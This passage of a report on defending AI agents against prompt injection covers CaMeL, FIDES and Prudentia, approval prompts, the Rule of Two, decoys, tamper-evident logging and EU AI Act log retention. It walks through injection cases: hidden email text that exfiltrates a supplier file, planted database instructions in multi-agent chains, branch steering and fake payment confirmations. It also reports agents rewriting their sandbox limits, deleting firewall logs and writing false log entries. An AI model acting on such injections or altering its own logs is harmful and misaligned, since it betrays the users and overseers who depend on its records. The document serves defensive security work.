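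The rule also blocks legitimate work. Suppose Maria asks for the invoice summary and tells the assistant to send the supplier file to Kim, her new bookkeeper. By the time the assistant tries to send the file, it has read two untrusted emails, and Kim isn't on the file's list of readers, so the software refuses the call even though Maria explicitly requested it.

### CaMeL and FIDES: planning without reading the attacker's text

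Google DeepMind's CaMeL avoids this problem by using two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes the plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results as variables, which the planning model never reads.
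3. If the plan requires someone to read an email, the interpreter passes it to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. Its answer becomes another variable.
4. Each variable carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks these against the rules before every tool call.

For Maria's original request, the plan would search her mail, have the quarantined model summarise the invoices and show her the result. The hidden paragraph could spoil the summary but could not add a send_mail step to the plan.

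CaMeL can also distinguish the two sessions with identical tool calls described earlier, in which the assistant emails the supplier file to Kim. If Maria requests the email, the plan includes it before the assistant reads anything. If the request appears only in a supplier's hidden text, the planning model never receives it.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also hides untrusted results in variables. Its planning model may open a variable if the task requires it, but everything the model does afterwards counts as untrusted. The planning model can also query the quarantined model for an answer from a fixed set, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an attacker's instruction, so a company could let the agent act on it, although the attacker can still influence the answer.

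Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of injections that succeeded in separate tests. The counts exclude cases that, in the researchers' judgement, the benchmark scored wrongly.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
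| Labels and rules, nothing hidden | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

The rules stopped every attack, but FIDES completed only about half of the banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking failures were by design, because those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an injection makes an agent do. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables.

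FIDES's guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so an outsider who can observe which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the private data. The guarantee also depends on someone labelling the data correctly. Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its software for building agents, and *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) warns that the software treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If Maria's firm connected a new supplier portal and forgot to label it, the software would trust an injection there as it trusts the firm's own data.

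### Later attacks on CaMeL's design

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in early results, CaMeL stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks and completed a comparable number of tasks. Later research has found weaknesses where agents pass work to each other and where a plan depends on outside facts.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asks the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. One agent fetches the applications from a database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinating agent's planner never reads this text, but its program pastes the summary into a request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it follows the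 planted instruction and emails the applications to the attacker.

The researchers send instructions and data to the next agent separately, and an interpreter refuses any instruction containing tool output. They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the new version. The models differed widely, however. Without CaMeL, GPT-4.1 followed 36.1% of the injections and GPT-5.5 followed none, so this test can't show any benefit for GPT-5.5.

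Strong models also lost less performance. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The new version reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two.

An attacker can also use false information to steer an agent without changing its plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Plans for browsing the web often include a step that dismisses cookie notices, so an attacker can display a fake notice and have the agent click on it. In an accounts office, a thief could similarly exploit a plan to pay each invoice by emailing their own bank details in place of the supplier's.

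*CaMeLoT* includes a rule that forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. This would stop the thief, but it would also stop the assistant from paying any invoice using details from an email, so Maria's firm would need a separate list of checked accounts. *CaMeLoT* also checks the whole plan against such rules before any tool runs. If a plan could break a rule, the software outputs the sequence of steps that would do so. The planner can use this sequence to repair the plan, and the company can keep it in the log.

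### Human approval

The software can ask the user to approve a call instead of refusing it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons are therefore unfair to information-flow control. In their view, an agent without labels completes more tasks only because the test lets it take risky actions that a real product would ask a person to approve. So they counted approvals on AgentDojo, assuming that the user approves every legitimate action. The table shows their results with the model o3-mini. Prudentia is their version of FIDES, in which the planner has access to the rules and tries to avoid breaking them.

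| Design | Approvals needed for completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels, nothing hidden | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Reducing the number of approval requests matters because people stop reading them. In the study of coding agents described earlier, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If an agent asks only when a call breaks a rule, and explains which data would go to whom, the user has a better reason to read the request. But the rules cover only security, so approval may still be necessary to catch mistakes the model makes without an attack.

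Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a document instead of each action. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can mark the email as trusted, and the agent can then do all ten without asking. This is convenient, but it is risky when the document contains text the user can't see. If Maria read the Brightwater email in her mail program and marked it as trusted, she would also approve the white paragraph. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of safer approval screens to future work.

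An approval leaves a record of who allowed the action and when. If a user approves a theft out of habit, that record can mislead an investigator, because it will show that the user authorised it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A simpler safeguard than labels and approvals, which take work to set up, is to avoid giving one agent a dangerous combination of abilities. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who can reach an agent with all three may be able to steal the data. In a case Willison discusses, the security company PromptArmor targeted Google's coding tool Antigravity with instructions hidden in tiny text on a web page. The tool collected credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out through its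 browser.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) summarises it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes something or communicates externally.

Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, calls this a generalisation of the trifecta. Meta's third property also covers harm done without sending anything, such as when an injected agent deletes files.

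Maria's assistant has all three properties. The firm could remove its ability to send mail, or require her approval for each message. Labels that track what the agent has read allow a more flexible rule. In Microsoft's prototype for the coding platform GitHub, an agent that has read both an untrusted public post and private code may not post publicly. If it has worked only with public material or only with private material, it can finish without asking for approval.

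A diagram accompanying Conffab's summary labels any two properties "Safe", which is too strong. In the talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine, Ariel Fogel said that research had already shown that attacks can work with only two of the properties. The magazine doesn't name the research, but the claim is plausible. The slanted news summary described earlier required only untrusted input and a reader who believed the answer. An agent with no private data could still post a malicious link after reading a hostile page. Meta aims only to avoid the most severe consequences of an injection, and Fogel also considers the rule helpful for limiting damage.

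Agents with memory create another gap, because the rule applies to one session at a time. In the earlier example of memory poisoning, the firm could stop the assistant from sending anything on Monday, when it reads suppliers' emails, and from reading email on Friday, when it sends the file. Each session would appear to follow the rule, but the note saved on Monday would give Friday's session all three properties. The firm would have to treat the note as untrusted input. Information-flow control would do this automatically if the labels carried over to stored notes.

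### Rules, permissions and destinations

Companies can also use narrower limits that require no labels.

**Rules on tool calls.** The system that receives a tool call can check it independently. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes a fictional travel agent, Varda, that may book a flight only after a payment. An attacker puts a fake payment confirmation into the conversation, and Varda books the flight. The booking system could have prevented this by looking up the transaction number in the payment database. Amit works for Akamai, which sells protection for AI systems, but this check doesn't require an AI product. The check misses attacks that use only genuine values, such as a real booking for the wrong person. Its refusals leave a valuable record, since an honest customer would rarely have a transaction number that doesn't exist.

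**Narrow and short-lived permissions.** An assistant that can only read mail can't send the supplier file, and the mail server would log any attempt as a denied request. Fogel also recommends credentials that expire quickly. These would not have helped Maria, whose file left within ten seconds, but they limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. At Hugging Face, secrets that lasted an hour would have expired long before OpenAI's agents ran their first command on a server, though the agents might have been able to take new ones. If each session has its own credential, investigators can also tell the agent's actions from the user's in the log.

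**Restricted destinations.** If the assistant could write only to existing contacts, the mail system would have refused the "records" address and logged the refusal. But a thief who had taken over Brightwater's mailbox could have asked for the file to be sent there. EchoLeak also sent its data through an approved Microsoft service. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) measured a similar weakness in a system called COBRA. Without maps of the operations on each website, COBRA blocked all five attacks that went to another domain, but none of the 14 that misused the permitted site. With the maps, it blocked all 19. COBRA's rules don't cover two further attacks, which put harmful content into text that the agent was allowed to write.

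These limits only work if the agent can't change them. Fogel described cases in which an agent's own output redefined the boundaries of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. He also pointed out that allow-lists can help an attacker if they approve a powerful command for every purpose. A list that lets the agent run send_mail is much less useful than one that also limits the recipients and attachments.

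### Decoys

A decoy is a file, account or credential that no legitimate task should touch. Maria's firm could put a spreadsheet of invented suppliers, called supplier-bank-details-backup.xlsx, in the finance folder and have the file system raise an alert when anything opens it. It could also leave a fake cloud-service password among the assistant's files. The service would record any attempt to use the password, even from a thief's own computer.

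A decoy doesn't stop an attack unless the alert also ends the session. It would have missed the invoice attack, because the hidden paragraph specified the real supplier file by name. Decoys are more likely to catch an injected agent that searches widely for anything valuable, as OpenAI's agents did when they collected credentials.

Decoys are also less reliable with agents than with people. An employee would seldom open an unfamiliar backup file, but an assistant might read every spreadsheet in the folder to answer a harmless question. The firm could therefore log reads of the decoy and raise an urgent alarm only if the agent tries to send the decoy's contents or use the fake password.

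### Refused calls and touched decoys as alarms

Suspicious text is a weak signal because much of it is harmless and current models ignore most injections. A refused call or a touched decoy is evidence of what the agent did after reading the text.

The hypothetical company's detector raised about 1,000 false alarms a day. Suppose the company used decoys instead, and they caught only three of its ten daily attacks and raised two false alarms a day. The company would receive five alerts a day, and 60% would be real. It would still miss seven attacks a day, but one analyst could investigate every alert properly.

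Refused calls aren't always this rare. In the test by Kolluri and colleagues, FIDES required 18.8 approvals across AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with no attacks. At that rate, the invented company's 100,000 daily sessions would produce more than 19,000 refusals, far more than its detector's false alarms. Benchmark tasks may break the rules more often than ordinary office work, but a company can't send every refusal to its security team.

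A security team could send refused calls to users first. For example, the software might ask a user, Maria, whether to send a supplier file to a "records" address. If she rejects the call and reports that she never requested it, the team receives an alert with a good chance of being real. The team can also prioritise calls that would send private data to a new recipient or that use a transaction number that doesn't exist.

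A refusal also helps investigators. Microsoft says its version of FIDES records the labels and the decision for each call, so the entry for Maria's session would identify the blocked tool and the label that caused the block. CaMeL also tracks the sources of each value, which AgentTracer has to infer from the agent's reasoning. But these records can include every source that might have influenced a call, so both invoices could appear, and someone would still have to read them to find the hidden paragraph.

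The strongest protection may raise no alarm. If CaMeL's planner never reads the Brightwater email, it doesn't try to send the file, so there is nothing to block. Maria gets her summary, but the firm doesn't learn that someone is attacking it through a supplier's email. The firm could find out by running a classifier over the stored emails later, when a false alarm wouldn't interrupt anyone's work.

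## What records should be kept, for how long, and how can they be protected?

The text an agent read is usually the best evidence of a prompt injection, but it is the part of the log most likely to contain private information. A company therefore has to decide how much of this text to keep, how long to keep it, and who may read it. It also has to protect the log from changes, including by the agent.

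### A minimum record

The questions an investigator has to answer after an incident are a guide to what the log should contain. The table applies those questions to the invoice email that made Maria's assistant send out the supplier file.

| Question | Record | In Maria's session |
|---|---|---|
| Who was involved? | Separate identifiers for the user, agent and session | m.osei; office-assistant; c-481 |
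| What did the user want? | The full request | Summarise this week's invoices |
| What did the agent read? | The text as the model received it, with its source | Both emails with their senders, including the hidden paragraph |
| What did the agent do? | Each tool's inputs and result | The recipient, the attachment and "sent" |
| Who allowed it? | Each approval, with the exact action it covered | No approval, because the assistant had standing permission to send mail |
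| What did the software prevent? | Each refused call, with the rule it broke | Nothing |
| Which system was it? | Versions of the model, standing instructions, tools and permissions | The versions in use that Friday |

The recipient of an action is easy to overlook when choosing what to log. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a draft on agents' identities and permissions that lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that these include the action but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would show that Maria's assistant sent an email, but not to whom.

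Records of approvals need similar detail. In one of Zhao's examples, an agent emails a document to an outside press address after a confirmation in its chat window. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment through a separate authorisation server, but the server has no record of that approval. The chat confirmation shows only that the agent's own interface recorded an approval under the user's account. Even an approval on the server would not show what the person understood.

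Ezell and colleagues propose a longer list in three groups: activity logs, documentation of the AI system and information about its tools. Besides the items in the table, they want developers to keep the model's written reasoning, a history of changes to the system, and settings such as the random seed, which help investigators re-run an incident. For each tool, they ask for its state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent used it. Their list has no separate entry for human approvals, which an investigator needs to tell a hijacked agent from a careless user.

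Maria's firm could not collect all of this, because the developer holds much of it. But the extra detail could help explain why an attack worked. In the EchoLeak case, the public advisories do not show whether Copilot misclassified the hidden commands as a user's request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences to diagnose the problem and judge the fix.

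Six government cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US cover several of the same items in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend logging each use of a tool and its results in a form people can read, along with changes to identities and permissions. They also want each agent to have its own identity, as does the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in advice covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

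There is little experience to show which of these records matter most. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as still in its early stages.

### A hash chain with three entries

An agent that can change its own log can destroy the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs.

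People with access to the log could still alter it, and a hash chain can reveal this. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a different one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, content of entry *n*)

Here *h*ₙ is the hash of entry *n*, and H is the function that computes it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' tool calls and builds its log this way, using the standard hash function SHA-256. The table shows three of Maria's entries with invented hashes, shortened to four characters.

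| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_mail, Brightwater | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | open_file, supplier-accounts.xlsx | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3 | send_mail, to the "records" address | b04a | 19f3 |

If someone changes the file name in entry 2 to "invoices.xlsx", the hash of entry 2 becomes e6d2. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, b04a, so anyone who checks the chain finds the mismatch.

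Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating entry 3 as well. The chain is then consistent again, but it ends in a58c instead of 19f3. The change can be detected only if somebody has a copy of 19f3 where the culprit can't reach it. *aiAuthZ* suggests using either storage that prevents changes or a transparency log, which is a public record that people can add to but not alter.

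*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, suggests storing such a copy after every privileged action in a high-risk system, but only at the end of each task in a low-risk simulator. Maria's session lasted 25 seconds, so if her firm stored a copy once an hour, someone could probably rewrite the log of the whole session before the next copy.

It also matters who holds the copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator runs the whole system, outsiders still have to trust the operator. A supplier who sued Maria's firm would have little reason to accept a hash that only the firm had kept.

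None of this is specific to AI. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a similar system for agents, traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

### Missing and false entries

A hash chain protects only the entries that reach the log. If the software had never written entry 3, the first two entries would still form a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another such system and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

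False entries also pass the check. A hash chain would have faithfully preserved the false commands in the transcripts of OpenAI's agents.

Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Zhao also gives a short proof that a better check of the same log would not solve the problem of omissions. Imagine two possible histories:

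- The agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval, and logs both.
- The agent sends the same two emails and logs them, but also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log.

The two logs are identical, so any test that uses only the log must give the same result for both histories. If the result is that a person approved every email, it is wrong for the second history.

The remedy is a second record from a system that the agent does not control. The firm could compare the agent's log with the mail server's list of every message sent from Maria's account. This would show any messages missing from the log, as well as any logged messages that the server has no record of, which may be invented.

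A second record has limits too. If Maria and her assistant share an account, the server's log can't show which of them sent a missing message. A second record also covers only what passes through the system that keeps it, so a mail server's log would not have included the data that left through a web page in ShadowLeak.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use.

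Article 12 lists specific records for certain biometric systems, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for other systems, so a company can't tell from the article alone whether it must keep prompts or tool results. Technical standards may eventually settle this. Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

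The Act also requires organisations to keep these logs, as shown in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text. Deployers are the organisations that use a high-risk system. Under Article 26, they must keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Providers, which develop the systems or sell them under their own name, must also keep the logs they control, under Articles 16 and 19. Authorities can request access to providers' logs.

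None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* gives recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education as examples.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I.

The Omnibus text, reproduced in the institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the wording of Articles 12 and 26 unchanged. But it allows the European Commission to limit some duties, including those in Article 12, for Annex I products that other EU law already regulates as strictly.

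An ordinary office assistant that summarises emails and invoices is unlikely to be high-risk, because the classification depends on what an organisation uses the system for. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience is not a safety component of a product, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This makes an office assistant less likely to count as high-risk under the rules for products, but it doesn't affect Annex III.

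The same assistant could therefore become high-risk if a company in the EU used it to rank job applicants. By changing the assistant's intended purpose, the company could also become its provider under Article 25 and take on a provider's duties. The CV-scoring system that David C uses to illustrate prompt injection would probably be high-risk for the same reason. But for most office agents, the AI Act will not determine what a company logs or how long it keeps the logs.

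### The case against keeping everything

A full log of Maria's sessions would contain copies of her emails, her suppliers' bank details and anything else her assistant opened. A coding agent's log could also contain passwords. Anthropic warns that tool inputs in Cowork's event stream, such as commands, may include sensitive values. Even without this content, the stream includes users' email addresses, the paths of connected folders, and error messages that can repeat part of a request.

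The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that AI agents are an attractive target because they bring together prompts, company data and credentials. If a log also holds copies of these, a thief could steal them from the log without hijacking the agent.

Full logs can also become very large, because an application resends the conversation with every model call. Suppose a session has *n* calls and each adds *k* tokens to the conversation. A log of every complete input then contains:

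*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2 tokens

If 50 calls each add 2,000 tokens to a conversation, the final conversation has 100,000 tokens, but a log that stores the whole conversation at every call has 2.55 million. A company can avoid most of this repetition by storing each passage once and listing which passages each call included. This also makes the log easier to read. The agencies point out that repetitive logs make it harder to find the important parts.

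### Ways to keep less

**Redaction.** Software can remove sensitive values from a log before storing it. But a filter that removes all email addresses would also remove the "records" address, which Maria's firm would need in order to block further messages to the thief. The firm could instead replace each address with a code and store the key separately. It could then identify the recipient after an attack, while people reading the log for other reasons could not.

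The firm could encrypt the content and let investigators open only the entries they need. *Agent Flight Recorder* makes this possible for individual events. Encryption preserves all the evidence, but the firm has to protect the keys for as long as it keeps the log. Investigators may also need to open many entries before they know which ones matter.

**Short retention of content.** The firm could delete the text after a month and keep the metadata for longer. In *aiAuthZ*, the software erases the encrypted content but keeps the log entry, including its outcome and a hash of the content. The chain stays valid because it covers that hash, not the encrypted text. If the Brightwater email were still in Maria's inbox, an investigator could hash it and compare the result with the hash in the log. A match would show that the assistant had read exactly that text, provided the software had hashed it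 in the same form.

**Records at the provider.** Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation requires it. They also suggest longer periods for riskier work, such as help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported an incident. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Relying on the provider's records saves the customer money, and the customer's own staff normally can't alter them. But if nobody detects an injection, the provider keeps the records of it only for the default period, and some customers have agreements that the provider will normally store nothing.

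### An attack discovered after four months

Some of the incidents in 2026 were discovered only weeks or months later. An attacker who steals bank details can also wait before using them. Suppose the supplier rings Maria four months after the theft, instead of three weeks. The table shows which records the firm would still have under different retention policies.

| Policy | What the log can still show | What the firm has lost |
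|---|---|---|
| Everything for six months | The whole attack | Nothing, but the record will expire in two months |
| Everything for a year, encrypted | The whole attack, once someone authorises access | Nothing, unless it has lost the keys |
| Content for a year, without addresses or account numbers | Maria's request and most of the hidden instruction | The recipient's address |
| Content for 30 days; metadata, recipients, file and email references, and content hashes for a year | When the file left, where it went and which emails the assistant had opened | Maria's request and the hidden text, unless the email is still in her inbox |
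| Content for 30 days; metadata alone for a year | That the assistant opened a file and sent a message | The recipient, the file's name and the reason for the message |
| Only the provider's record, for 30 days | Nothing | The whole session |

If the firm kept the recipient and the file name with the metadata, it could still warn all 41 suppliers and search for other messages to the same address. These fields are personal data too, but they reveal much less than the full text of everyone's emails.

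A firm could combine this policy with longer retention for risky sessions. It might normally delete content after 30 days, but keep it for a year if the agent sent a file to a new recipient or attempted a call that the software refused. This rule would have preserved Maria's session even if nobody had recognised the attack. It would miss an injection that only changed an answer, or one that sent data to an existing contact whose mailbox the attacker had taken over.

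Whatever the policy, the firm should suspend automatic deletion as soon as it suspects an attack, so that no evidence expires during the investigation.
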